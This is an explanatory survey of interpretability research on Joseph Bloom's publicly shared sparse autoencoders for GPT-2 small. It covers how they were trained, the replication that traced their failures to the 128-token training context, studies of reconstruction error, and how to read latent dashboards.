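# What research on shared sparse autoencoders has established about GPT-2 small

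## GPT-2 small and the autoencoders that researchers share

OpenAI released GPT-2 small, the smallest of its GPT-2 language models, in 2019. It is far weaker than today's commercial models, but researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what a neural network computes internally, still study it, partly because so many of them have studied it before. In February 2024 Joseph Bloom published twelve sparse autoencoders for it, one for each layer. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that rewrites the model's internal state as a sum of a few entries from a long learned list. Researchers hope that each entry matches something a person can recognise, such as the names of presidents or passages about violence.

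Anyone could download Bloom's autoencoders, so people who would never have trained their own could study the same ones as everyone else. Dozens of studies followed, and more were still appearing in late 2026. Using the same autoencoders lets one study check or extend another, but it doesn't guarantee that the studies together produce lasting knowledge of the model.

### The model

GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, according to its standard model card, Hugging Face's *GPT-2*. OpenAI trained it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, excluding Wikipedia. The model has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and reads up to 1,024 tokens at once. At every position, it produces a score, called a logit, for each token that could come next. A fixed formula then turns the logits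 into probabilities.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers. The model first converts each token into a vector of 768 numbers that encodes the token and its position. This vector starts the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer consists of an attention layer and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention layer contains 12 heads, each of which copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. The MLP works on one token at a time. It maps the vector to a row of units called neurons, applies a non-linear function to each, and maps the result back to 768 numbers. If x is the stream before a layer, a the output of the attention layer and m the output of the MLP, the stream afterwards is x + a + m. After the last layer, a normalisation step and one large matrix convert the stream into logits.

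### Why single neurons are hard to read

The obvious way to study a model like GPT-2 small, looking at the text that activates a given neuron, often works poorly because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on the context. Such neurons are called polysemantic.

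In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) offered an explanation they called superposition. A network may represent more features (properties of the text) than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. For example, three directions fit into a two-dimensional plane at 120 degrees to one another. Suppose each direction stands for a feature. When one feature is present with strength 1, a reading along its direction gives 1 and a reading along either of the others gives −0.5, which a unit that cuts off negative values turns into 0, so the overlap causes no error. When two features are present together, each of them reads 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme therefore works well if features rarely occur together and the network can tolerate some error when they do. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024)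 describes the hypothesis in terms of almost perpendicular directions, and a space of 768 dimensions has room for a great many of them.

If this is right, the units to look for are directions rather than individual neurons. The evidence for this is less direct in real language models than in toy networks. *Toy Models of Superposition* relies mainly on consistency with the theory, which predicts very polysemantic neurons wherever features are rare. Neurons in the first MLP layer of language models do tend to be very polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to carry over to real models, but they were much less sure about the geometric patterns they had seen in the toy ones.

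### What a sparse autoencoder computes

A sparse autoencoder is a way of searching for those directions without deciding in advance what they should mean. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form, which in simplified notation is:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

Here x is the vector taken from the model, which has 768 numbers for the residual stream. The encoder E compares x with a learned pattern for each latent, or unit of the autoencoder. ReLU replaces negative results with zero, which gives z, a list of activations that are mostly zero after training. The decoder D holds one direction per latent, and each active latent adds its direction to the reconstruction x̂ in proportion to its activation. The vectors b and c are learned offsets. The full set of latents is called the dictionary, and it is usually many times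 larger than 768.

Training keeps GPT-2's weights fixed and adjusts E, D, b and c to minimize the following loss, averaged over many activations.

Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the activations multiplied by a constant λ. A larger λ leads to smaller activations but more reconstruction error.

The L1 penalty can favor one combined latent over two separate ones. Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and every decoder direction has the usual length of 1, ignoring the offsets. Two latents along the axes can reconstruct the activation exactly, with activations 3 and 4, giving an L1 penalty of 7. A single latent along (0.6, 0.8) can also reconstruct it exactly, with activation 5, since 5 × 0.6 = 3 and 5 × 0.8 = 4. The penalty is then only 5, so the combined latent gives the lower loss.

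That calculation does not depend on what the axes mean. If one stood for "red" and the other for "triangle", a latent for red triangles would give a lower loss, even if the model handled colour and shape separately. The loss is lower only on inputs that contain both in roughly that proportion, and the autoencoder still needs a way to represent red squares. The number of combined latents therefore depends partly on the size of the dictionary. A latent that fires on a recognisable kind of text is good evidence of a regularity in the activations, but weaker evidence that the model uses that regularity as a unit.

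The penalty also makes latents activate too weakly. If the diagonal latent has activation a, the loss is (5 − a)² + λa, which is smallest at a = 5 − λ/2, slightly below the correct value of 5. Gao and colleagues avoid this with a variant called TopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latents on each token.

### The measures that recur

L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. In the example above, it is 2 for the axis latents and 1 for the combined one. Researchers want a low L0, and they use the L1 penalty as a substitute that training can optimize.

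Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors. It is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, divided by the product of their lengths. The result is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. The two axis latents have a similarity of 0 with each other, and of 0.6 and 0.8 with the diagonal. Researchers use cosine similarity to match latents between dictionaries. A high value means that two latents add nearly the same vector when active, but they may be active on different tokens, since that depends on their encoders.

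Cross-entropy loss measures how well the model predicts text. It is the average, over all positions, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. GPT-2 small scores about 3.3 on the kind of text Bloom used, the same loss it would get by giving the correct token a probability of about 1 in 27 every time. To test an autoencoder, researchers replace x with x̂ partway through a run, let the remaining layers finish, and measure how much the loss rises.

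Some studies convert the rise in loss into a percentage, which is easier to misread than the rise itself. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, define "loss recovered" on a scale where 100% is the undisturbed model and 0% is the model with the activation set to zero. Zeroing the residual stream damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well on this scale. Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder on GPT-4 that scored 98.2%, but substituting its reconstructions left a model only about as good as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

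The remaining tools, ablation and steering, are interventions. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by setting a latent to zero or replacing a head's output with its average over a reference set of texts. In steering, the experimenter adds a multiple of a decoder direction to the stream, or holds a latent at a chosen value, and observes how the output changes. Reading the texts on which a latent fires reveals only a correlation, whereas interventions can show that the latent's direction affects what the model does. However, adding a large enough multiple of nearly any direction will change the output.

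### How Bloom made the twelve autoencoders

Bloom (2024) described *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* as a fairly informal post. Bloom did the work in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars research training programme, with Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy as mentors. Bloom chose GPT-2 small because the field had studied it extensively and it had become a kind of prototype, despite its modest abilities. Bloom chose the residual stream because it holds the total of everything earlier layers have written. A dictionary for each layer might show how features arise from earlier features and how the population of features changes with depth.

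Bloom used the same training setup for every layer. Each dictionary has 32 latents for each of the stream's 768 numbers, or 24,576 in all. Training used 300 million tokens from OpenWebText, a public collection of web text, with an L1 coefficient of 8 × 10⁻⁵ and a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁴. Neuronpedia's catalogue entry for the layer 6 autoencoder, *gpt2-small · 6-res-jb*, lists a context of 128 tokens, an eighth of the model's maximum, so a latent that tracks something over several pages would have had little chance to form.

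Each autoencoder took about three hours to train, compared with twenty hours for an earlier attempt with about 50,000 latents and a billion tokens. Bloom first attributed much of the improvement to "ghost gradients", an extra loss term that pushes dead latents (those that never fire) towards whatever part of the activation the live ones fail to reconstruct. A reader then found a mistake in the code. After further runs, Bloom reported that ghost gradients had not been working as intended, and that simply making the dictionary smaller had reduced the number of dead latents. The autoencoders were still good enough to keep. In the released set, about 80% of the latents are alive in layer 0, and all of them are alive from layer 6 onwards. Replacing one layer's activation with its reconstruction raises the model's loss from 3.3 to between 3.32 and 3.57.

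Two details of the recipe affect comparisons between layers. First, each autoencoder takes the residual stream before its layer has acted, so the "layer 0" autoencoder receives only the initial encoding of tokens and positions, and the "layer 8" one receives the stream after layers 0 to 7 have acted. Second, L0 climbs from about 12 in layer 0 to 71 in layer 9, and this may partly be an effect of training rather than a property of the model. Activations get longer with depth. Doubling an activation's length quadruples its squared error but only doubles its L1 penalty, so a fixed coefficient encourages sparsity less strongly in later layers. Georg Lang pointed this out to Bloom, who included it in the post.

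Bloom compared sparse autoencoders to DNA sequencing and extended the comparison in the discussion below the post. Laboratories run a sequencing method many times before they trust it, and Bloom said people should likewise train many autoencoders on one model and check that they give very similar results.

### Neuronpedia and the later releases

Much of the sharing happens through Neuronpedia, an open-source website for exploring and steering the internals of AI models. Soon after Bloom's post appeared, the site's developer uploaded more than 3,000 latents from each layer and labelled the set "res-jb", for "residuals by Joseph Bloom". Every latent has a page showing the texts that activate it most, the latents closest to it by cosine similarity, and a short explanation written by a language model. The explanations are convenient but need checking. Latent 14,492 of layer 0 has two explanations,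 "specific numerical values" and a longer version that adds weights, counts and measures, and neither has a score for accuracy. A latent from a later release is labelled "technical terms and concepts in software development, legal issues, and political conflicts", which might mean that the latent is polysemantic or just that the language model explained it badly.

OpenAI released autoencoders for GPT-2 small's MLP layers in December 2023, before Bloom's set came out, but Bloom's set became the default. The loading instructions for Google's *Gemma Scope 2*, a large suite of autoencoders for much newer models, still use its name as the example release.

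The later releases differ in which part of the model they were trained on and in their training objective. Kissane and colleagues trained theirs on attention layers, using the outputs of all 12 heads in a layer joined end to end, so that researchers can measure how much of a latent's decoder direction comes from each head. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) changed the objective in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, a project led from the safety organisation Apollo Research. A direction can account for a lot of the variation in an activation and hardly affect the model's predictions, so they replaced the reconstruction error with a measure of how much the model's output probabilities change when the reconstruction is substituted for the original activation. In one version, they also trained the autoencoders to keep later layers' activations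 close to the originals.

OpenAI's "v5" suite uses the TopK method of Gao and colleagues. In *Feature Splitting for GPT2-Small*, Bloom released eight dictionaries of different sizes for one layer to study the effect of size. The newest entry, *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026), uses independent component analysis, a much older statistical method, instead of an autoencoder. The method rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, then rotates the axes until the values along them look as little like a bell curve as possible. The reasoning is that values along a direction for a specific concept should be near zero on most tokens and large on a few. The method can return at most 768 components per layer, each with a positive and a negative side.

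The table follows the dates in Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small*, the site's list of releases for the model.

| Release | Listed | Reads from | Size of each dictionary | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-output autoencoders (Kissane and colleagues) | March 2024 | Joined head outputs, all 12 layers | 24,576 or 49,152 | Reconstruction with L1 penalty |
| End-to-end autoencoders (Braun and colleagues) | May 2024 | Residual stream before layers 2, 6 and 10 | 46,080 | Match the model's output, with L1 penalty |
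| OpenAI v5 (Gao and colleagues) | June 2024 | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output | 32,768 or 131,072 | Reconstruction with TopK, 64-token contexts |
| Size series (Bloom) | July 2024 | Residual stream before layer 8 | Eight sizes, 768 to 98,304 | Reconstruction with L1 penalty |
| ICA Lens (Liu and Han) | November 2026 | Residual stream after each layer | 768 components | Independent component analysis |

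In the table, the same layer number can refer to different points in the residual stream. The ICA components and OpenAI's residual-stream dictionaries use the stream after the numbered layer, while Bloom's autoencoders use the stream before it. The ICA components for layer 7 therefore describe the same vector as Bloom's autoencoder for layer 8.

### Who received the drink?

Several studies of these dictionaries borrow a task from earlier work on the same model. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small continues sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is Mary, the indirect object, so they called the task indirect object identification. They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the logit for Mary minus the logit for John. Across 100,000 such sentences it averaged 3.56,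 which makes Mary about 35 times as probable as John, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

They traced the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which form a circuit (a subset of the model's components that accounts for a behaviour). At the second "John", duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that the name has occurred before. The induction heads rely on previous-token heads, which mark each token with the one before it. S-inhibition heads, named after the subject S of the sentence, carry the result to the end of the text and turn the name-mover heads' attention away from John. The name movers then attend to Mary and copy her name to the output. The circuit also includes negative name movers, which lower the model's preference for the correct answer, and backup name movers, which take over when the regular ones are missing.

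To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every other head with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The logit difference fell only to 3.10, or 87% of the original. The circuit did less well on harder tests. Removing all the name movers from the model reduced the logit difference by just 5%, which revealed the backups. A search also found groups of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, by up to 3.09 in logit difference. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs running throughout and did not explain their part in the task.

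The circuit also identifies which heads pass information more precisely than it describes what that information is. Wang and colleagues mixed outputs from altered sentences and found that the S-inhibition heads transmit both the identity of the repeated name and the position where it first appeared. Position had more than twice as much effect as identity. The position information seemed to be relative, since adding text at the start of the sentence made no difference, but they could not fully explain how the heads encode it. Attention-output autoencoders later let researchers examine what the heads transmit.

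## What happens when a reconstruction replaces the real activation

An autoencoder can help explain GPT-2 small only if its reconstructions keep the information that later layers use. Replacing the real activation with the reconstruction tests this directly. Choosing a baseline for judging the damage to the model's output is harder, and the experiments on GPT-2 small differ mainly in that choice.

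### Bloom's measurements, layer by layer

Bloom replaced the real activations with reconstructions from each of the twelve autoencoders, one at a time, and published the results below in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. Variance explained is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces. Without any replacement, the model's loss is 3.3.

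| Layer | Variance explained | L0 | Loss after substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.15% | 12.24 | 3.32 |
| 1 | 98.37% | 14.68 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 98.07% | 18.80 | 3.37 |
| 3 | 96.97% | 25.75 | 3.48 |
| 4 | 95.77% | 33.14 | 3.44 |
| 5 | 94.90% | 43.61 | 3.45 |
| 6 | 93.90% | 49.68 | 3.44 |
| 7 | 93.08% | 57.29 | 3.45 |
| 8 | 92.57% | 65.47 | 3.45 |
| 9 | 92.05% | 71.10 | 3.45 |
| 10 | 91.12% | 53.79 | 3.52 |
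| 11 | 93.30% | 59.16 | 3.57 |

Variance explained falls steadily from layer 0 to layer 10, but the loss doesn't rise steadily with it. From layer 4 to layer 9, the autoencoders explain less and less of the variance, yet the loss stays at 3.44 or 3.45. The layer 3 autoencoder explains more of the variance than any of those six but gives a higher loss. The layer 11 autoencoder explains slightly more than the layer 7 autoencoder but gives a much higher loss. Comparisons between layers are only suggestive, because an error at layer 3 passes through more of the model than an error at layer 11. Still, some of the variance an autoencoder misses seems to affect the loss far more than the rest, and variance explained doesn't show how much of the missing variance is of that kind.

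The ghost-gradient bug does not undermine these figures, because Bloom measured the loss on the finished autoencoders. The code applied ReLU before the exponential function that the method calls for. A dead latent's input is negative, so ReLU turned it into zero and the latent's encoder received no corrective signal, which affected which latents survived training.

### A replication that failed at first

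In the comments below the post, the interpretability researcher Samuel Marks tried to reproduce the table's results for layers 1 and 7, chosen more or less at random, using separate evaluation code. The L0 figures matched Bloom's, but the losses were 5.95 and 4.29, compared with Bloom's 3.33 and 3.45. Marks thought the bug was equally likely to be in Bloom's code or the new code.

Bloom reran the evaluation on more data and again found low losses. Bloom had also generated text from the model with the reconstructions in place, and it seemed about as good as usual. Perhaps Marks had read the wrong point in the residual stream, used a different dataset, or included a lot of padding (filler tokens that bring short texts up to a standard length). Marks confirmed that the activations were the right ones, switched to OpenWebText, the dataset Bloom had used, and got losses of 6.45 for layer 1 and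 4.38 for layer 7. A loss of 6.45 corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 1 in 630 every time, compared with about 1 in 28 for Bloom's loss of 3.33.

Another researcher, Logan Riggs, found the cause. On the first 128 tokens of a text, the length Bloom had used in training, the autoencoders worked as Bloom had reported, but they did much worse after that. Bloom had also tested them on texts of that length, while Marks had used texts of any length. Marks reproduced Bloom's results after cutting the texts to 128 tokens. The 6.45 figure is an average that includes the early positions, where the autoencoder works, so the loss at later positions must have been higher.

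Marks had also trained autoencoders for Pythia-70M, a small model from a different family, on texts of up to 128 tokens, and those did not break down on longer texts. The most likely explanation in the thread was that the two models encode position differently. GPT-2 small adds a separate learned vector for each of its 1,024 positions, so an autoencoder trained only on the first 128 positions has not been trained on the vectors for later ones. Pythia instead encodes position by rotating vectors inside its attention heads.

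Later in February 2024, Anders and Bloom (2024), in *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders*, stress-tested the twelve autoencoders to see whether their errors follow a pattern, with the short training context as one possible cause. A commenter on the post agreed that the position vector was probably most of what the layer 0 autoencoder got wrong, since the residual stream at that point contains only the token and position vectors. But the commenter doubted that it could also explain the later autoencoders' failures, because activations at later layers are about ten times as large and the position vector makes up only a small part of them.

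Anyone who reuses Bloom's autoencoders should therefore keep to 128 tokens or measure the loss at the lengths they need. The problem barely shows in the usual statistics. On long texts, Marks found 15 active latents per token at layer 1, practically the same number as Bloom found, and 95% of variance explained, even though the model's predictions had collapsed. Marks suggested reporting the loss both at the training length and at arbitrary lengths. The same caution may apply to the v5 autoencoders, which OpenAI trained on contexts of only 64 tokens.

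### Is a rise of 0.3 large?

Bloom had called the reconstruction scores "pretty good". One reader objected that on the Pile, a large public text dataset, a difference of 0.3 in loss is roughly the gap between Pythia 410M and Pythia 2.8B, which is nearly seven times larger. Bloom had also inserted only one autoencoder at a time. The reader expected the errors to add up if all twelve were inserted together, possibly faster than linearly, unless the autoencoders all lost mostly the same information.

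Another participant thought the comparison was probably about right but could not be exact, because The Pile and OpenWebText contain different text, the two model families split text into tokens differently, and there is no smaller GPT-2 to compare with. The figure of 0.3 is also close to the worst case, since the rise is 0.15 or less at nine of the twelve layers. These are averages, though, and the rise may be very uneven across data points. Someone who had run a similar test on one layer of GPT-2 small recalled that most data points hardly changed, while a long tail became much worse.

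Bloom largely conceded the point and proposed saying instead that the scores were good compared with earlier results. Bloom also returned to the comparison with DNA sequencing. If a laboratory gets one or two base pairs of a gene wrong and puts the printed gene into a bacterium, the bacterium may die, so small errors in a fairly accurate measurement can still have large consequences.

The argument then turned to whether the loss matters. One researcher held that a low loss on all text is necessary only if the goal is a working replacement for the whole model, and not for explaining a narrow task or for monitoring and steering a model. The objector replied that almost any method can explain a narrow enough set of inputs. For a single token, one can call the whole activation vector at each layer "the feature", connect these features with one number per layer, and reproduce the computation perfectly,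 but this would not explain any other input. The objector argued that a network of limited size must reuse general algorithms across many tasks, so if the explanations of separate tasks don't fit together into a good reconstruction on all text, they have probably missed those algorithms.

The researcher answered that large models might owe their abilities to a huge number of simple heuristics, which would leave few general algorithms to miss. Some narrow explanations also apply outside the cases that produced them. For example, Wang and colleagues used their account of the indirect-object circuit to construct sentences that would mislead the model. The researcher admitted that neither side could prove its case.

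A small experiment in the same thread gives the objector some support. One participant kept only the strongest latents in a residual-stream reconstruction and checked whether an attention head still attended to "Mary" rather than "John". Three latents were enough. When the participant changed "John" to "Martha", more were needed, which suggests that the crude reconstruction had looked sufficient because the first version of the task was easy.

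### Are the errors worse than noise?

*SAE Reconstruction Errors Are (Empirically) Pathological* (Gurnee, March 2024) compares two ways of altering a real activation in a single language model. Gurnee measured the distance between the activation and its reconstruction, then moved the activation the same distance in a random direction. If an autoencoder's errors were like ordinary measurement noise, the reconstruction and the randomly moved activation should disturb the model about equally.

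Gurnee measured the disturbance using the loss and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far one set of probabilities is from another. If p is the probability the undisturbed model gives a token and q is the probability after the change, the divergence is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all possible next tokens. It is zero when the probabilities stay the same.

At every layer, the reconstructions did about 2 to 4.5 times as much damage as the random displacements on both measures. Gurnee ruled out one obvious cause, which is that the L1 penalty tends to make latents activate too weakly. Rare tokens did not explain the gap either, because its size barely correlated with token frequency. Gurnee called the errors pathological and hoped others would replicate the result.

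Gurnee also listed a less interesting explanation, that a random direction might be a poor baseline. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and the later layers may make little use of many of the 768 available. If they respond to only 100 perpendicular directions, a random displacement has on average 13% of its squared length (100/768) in those directions. An autoencoder's error comes from an attempt to rebuild real activations, so it could have most of its length there. One commenter thought this explanation was correct.

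*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up by Lee and Heimersheim, which found that the errors were no longer pathologically large when compared with more realistic disturbances. One way to make a disturbance more realistic is to draw random points from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations, so that the displacement favours the directions in which real activations vary.

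Lee and Heimersheim's results don't overturn Gurnee's measurements, but they make them much weaker evidence of a special defect in autoencoders. Much of the gap seems to arise because any displacement that resembles real variation changes the model's output more than one in an arbitrary direction. The errors are still harmful, since using a better baseline doesn't change how much they raise the loss. Engels, Riggs Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, worked mainly on newer models than GPT-2 and found that a linear transformation of the original activation predicts a large part of the error vector. That part of the error is systematic rather than random, so the dictionary may be leaving out something with a structure of its own.

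### Activations assembled from latents

A decoder turns any list of latent activations into a vector, including combinations the model would never produce. Giglemiani and colleagues used this to test whether a real activation is just a "bag" of latents, meaning any similar number of latents at similar strengths would do equally well.

Later work built on an experiment by Heimersheim and Mendel, who gradually pushed an early activation of GPT-2 away from its starting value and recorded how far the activation after the last layer moved. Small pushes away from a real activation had little effect, a pattern they called an activation plateau. Further out, the last layer's activation changed abruptly. This change came at a shorter distance when they pushed towards another real activation than towards a random point.

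Giglemiani and colleagues repeated this with Bloom's layer 1 autoencoder on ten-token prompts, changing only the last token's activation. Each run moved the activation towards a target in up to 100 steps of length 0.5. The maximum distance, 50, is close to the typical length of an activation at that point in the model, about 56. They did 1,000 runs for each kind of target and recorded the step at which the last layer's activation was changing fastest.

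Three kinds of target were made by swapping the latents active in the starting activation for others and keeping the original strengths. The first kind used random replacements, the second used latents that fire about as often as the originals, and the third also roughly matched the originals' cosine similarities to the strongest latent. The table compares these targets with real activations and with random points from a matching normal distribution. The gap is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest difference between two cumulative distributions. A gap of zero would mean that a target behaves exactly like real activations.

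| Target of the push | Mean step of fastest change | Gap, fixed steps | Gap, proportional steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another real activation | 41.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Random point | 52.5 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Latents chosen at random | 51.3 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Latents matched for frequency | 49.9 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Latents matched for frequency and similarity | 43.5 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

With fixed steps, the last kind of target came close to real activations, and Giglemiani and colleagues concluded that the relationships between latents matter. But the targets lie at different distances from the start, which affects when the change comes. To remove this effect, they repeated the test with steps proportional to the distance, so that step 50 was always halfway. Most of the advantage then disappeared, and of the three kinds of target, the one with randomly chosen latents came closest to real activations. Their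 text ranks this kind last in the proportional test, which doesn't match their figures.

Their second experiment is better evidence against the bag of latents. This time they started from the artificial activations, pushed towards random points and counted the steps until the last layer's activation had moved by a distance of 20. Real activations had the widest plateaus. Activations matched for both frequency and similarity had plateaus no wider than those of random points, and activations matched for frequency alone had narrower ones. Something about real combinations of latents makes the model resistant to small disturbances, and neither kind of matching reproduced it. Giglemiani and colleagues did not try to reproduce which latents tend to occur together, so that remains a possible explanation.

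They also ran a control directly relevant to Gurnee's result. Pushing towards the reconstruction of a real activation gave a mean step of 41.5, against 41.1 for real activations in that run, with a gap of only 0.02. The reconstructions also had plateaus around them. With proportional steps, the change came slightly later than for real activations (53.3 against 51.6), so the reconstruction does lose something, but the model responds to it almost as it does to a real activation. This may not hold at layer 10, because the test conditions were favourable. By Bloom's measurements, substitution at layer 1 raises the loss by only 0.03, and ten tokens is far below the length at which the autoencoders fail.

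### Training on the effect instead of the error

If the size of an error says little about its effect, one remedy is to train on the effect, as Braun and colleagues did with their end-to-end autoencoders. In simplified form, their objective is:

Loss = KL(p, p̂) + λ‖z‖₁

Here p stands for the model's output probabilities with the original activation and p̂ for those with the reconstruction. The training signal must pass back through all the later layers to reach the autoencoder, so each training step requires more computation.

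With this objective, a reconstruction could produce the right predictions by making the later layers compute in an unusual way, and its latents would then be little help in understanding how GPT-2 small normally works. To prevent this, Braun and colleagues also trained one version to keep the later layers' activations close to the originals.

They found that end-to-end autoencoders preserve more of the model's performance than ordinary ones with the same number of active latents. End-to-end training optimises almost exactly that, so the result is only weak evidence that the individual latents are better units of analysis. Lee and Heimersheim tested the latents more directly by moving activations along the latents' decoder directions. According to Giglemiani and colleagues, the end-to-end latents in that test did not affect the model's output more strongly than ordinary ones.

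### The same autoencoders in 2026

Yin and Yu (2026), in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, remeasured Bloom's twelve autoencoders on texts of 128 tokens, which is within the training length. At every layer, the rise in loss was within 0.03 of Bloom's figure. They also found an L0 of 13 at layer 0, which supports the 12.24 in Bloom's table rather than the 5 in the post's opening summary.

Yin and Yu mainly aim to improve the autoencoders without training new ones from scratch. They replace the encoder's ReLU with a ratio of two polynomials, here a cubic divided by a quadratic, and let training adjust the coefficients. All latents share the same coefficients, so the change adds about eight parameters to an autoencoder with nearly 38 million. They copy Bloom's weights, start with a curve that imitates ReLU, and then fine-tune everything together.

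With about the same number of active latents as before, the rise in loss shrank by 17% to 64% at each of the twelve layers. At layer 11 it fell from 0.243 to 0.168. At layer 3 it fell from 0.162 to 0.059, even though the squared reconstruction error shrank by only 4%. At layer 4 it fell by 41%, while the error shrank by 2%. Such mismatches in Bloom's table could reflect differences between layers, but this comparison keeps the layer, the rest of the model and the approximate number of active latents the same. It is therefore the clearest evidence on these autoencoders that the size of an error is a poor guide to its effect.

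The new curve may not account for most of the improvement. Fine-tuning changed every weight, and Yin and Yu report that with the ordinary L1 penalty their method only reproduced the original trade-off between error and sparsity. They improved on it by instead penalising an approximate count of the active latents, which, unlike the L1 penalty, does not push down the strength of a latent that is clearly active.

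The researchers also don't claim that the upgraded latents are easier to interpret. They tested how well simple classifiers could use the latents on a Pythia model, not GPT-2 small, and accuracy was practically unchanged. At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, the share of live latents fell from 100% to 92%. Fine-tuning may also have changed what some latents respond to, so Neuronpedia's pages for Bloom's latents may not describe the upgraded ones.

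Yin and Yu's work also shows how easily a shared autoencoder can be applied at the wrong point in the model. In another of their measurements, Bloom's layer 6 autoencoder raises the loss by 0.180 instead of 0.142. They describe reading the stream after layer 6 for that measurement, although Bloom trained the autoencoder on the stream before it. They also drew part of the text from the Pile, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

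Substituting a whole reconstruction tests all the latents at once. Researchers who explain a behaviour or steer a model usually work with a few latents, and they often assume that the latents' effects add up. The decoder does add the latents' directions, but the layers that follow are not linear. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how far the assumption holds. In their main procedure, they take the 16 most active latents on a prompt and remove random subsets of them from the activation, leaving everything else in place, including the part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. They then fit a formula that gives each latent a fixed contribution to the output and test it on other subsets. The additivity residual is the share of the variation that the formula fails to explain.

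GPT-2 small is a side case in their work. They used Bloom's autoencoders for four layers and one task, copying a repeated name. At layer 4 the residual was 0.298, so about 30% of the variation depended on which latents were present together. Adding a term for every pair of latents recovered only about a third of that. At layer 10 the residual was 0.013, and pairs accounted for 95% of it. For this task, adding up the effects of single latents therefore carries little risk at layer 10 but would often be misleading at layer 4.

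The improvement with depth may be due more to GPT-2 small than to the latents. Little computation remains after layer 10, and if it were exactly linear, the residual would be zero for any set of directions. Ma and colleagues examined this on newer Gemma, Mistral and Llama models by mixing the selected contributions into new ones with the same total. The residual of these arbitrary mixtures also fell with depth in eight of nine comparisons, but the autoencoders' own latents had lower residuals than the mixtures in all 18 combinations of model and task. It remains unclear how much of the result at layer 10 of GPT-2 small comes from Bloom's latents.

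Predictions about particular latents can also be quite wrong even when the residual is low. Suppose that removing either of two latents lowers the logit difference by 1, while removing both lowers it by 3. Adding the separate effects predicts a drop of 2, which is a third too small. Yet across the four possible combinations, the best additive formula still explains 95% of the variation, leaving a residual of only 0.05.

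## What inspecting individual latents has shown

To explain or steer a behaviour with a few latents, researchers have to decide what each one represents. Each of Bloom's dictionaries contains 24,576 latents, so researchers usually start from an automatically generated summary page and a label written by a language model. These are quick to read, but several studies have found that they can be incomplete or wrong.

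### Reading a dashboard

Researchers call such a summary page a dashboard. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* includes several, among them one for a layer 2 latent that Bloom called "President".

Most people first read the list of texts on which the latent was most active, where each token is marked with the strength of the activation. They look for what the texts have in common, in this case the title "President". A histogram shows how often the latent fires at each strength, and a density figure gives the share of all tokens on which it fires. The dashboard also lists the tokens whose logits the decoder direction raises most (the promoted tokens) and lowers most (the suppressed tokens). The "President" latent promotes the first names of presidents, which are likely to come next. A latent can therefore respond to one thing and promote another,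 and a good description covers both.

The list of suppressed tokens is usually less helpful. For a layer 0 latent that seems to respond to the word "positioning", Neuronpedia lists "mit", "Inquiry" and "jit".

Bloom's other examples include a layer 2 latent for the token "c" at the start of a split word, a layer 5 latent for short passages of thanks or apology, and a layer 10 latent for violence and conflict. The examples seem to progress from word fragments to topics in later layers, but Bloom chose them by hand and called them anecdotal, so they are weak evidence of a trend.

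How much a reader can learn from a latent's top texts depends on how often the latent fires. Neuronpedia builds its dashboards from 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, about 3.1 million tokens. According to Bloom, most latents in a good dictionary fire between once in 100,000 and once in 1,000 tokens. In the whole sample, a latent at the rare end of that range fires about 31 times, few enough for a reader to check every case, while one at the common end fires about 3,100 times. Twenty top examples would be less than 1% of those 3,100, and they would be the strongest cases rather than typical ones. Bloom warned that such examples can be very misleading and suggested a research project to look for misleading dashboards.

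### What latents promote

In *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, Bloom and Lin (2024) looked beyond the top of the list to a latent's effect on the whole vocabulary. They studied the layer 8 dictionary, which they chose for no particular reason. For each latent they computed:

w = Ud

Here d is the latent's decoder direction and U is the matrix that converts the residual stream into logits after the last layer. The result, w, has one number for each of the 50,257 tokens. Applying U to a vector from an earlier layer is called the logit lens.

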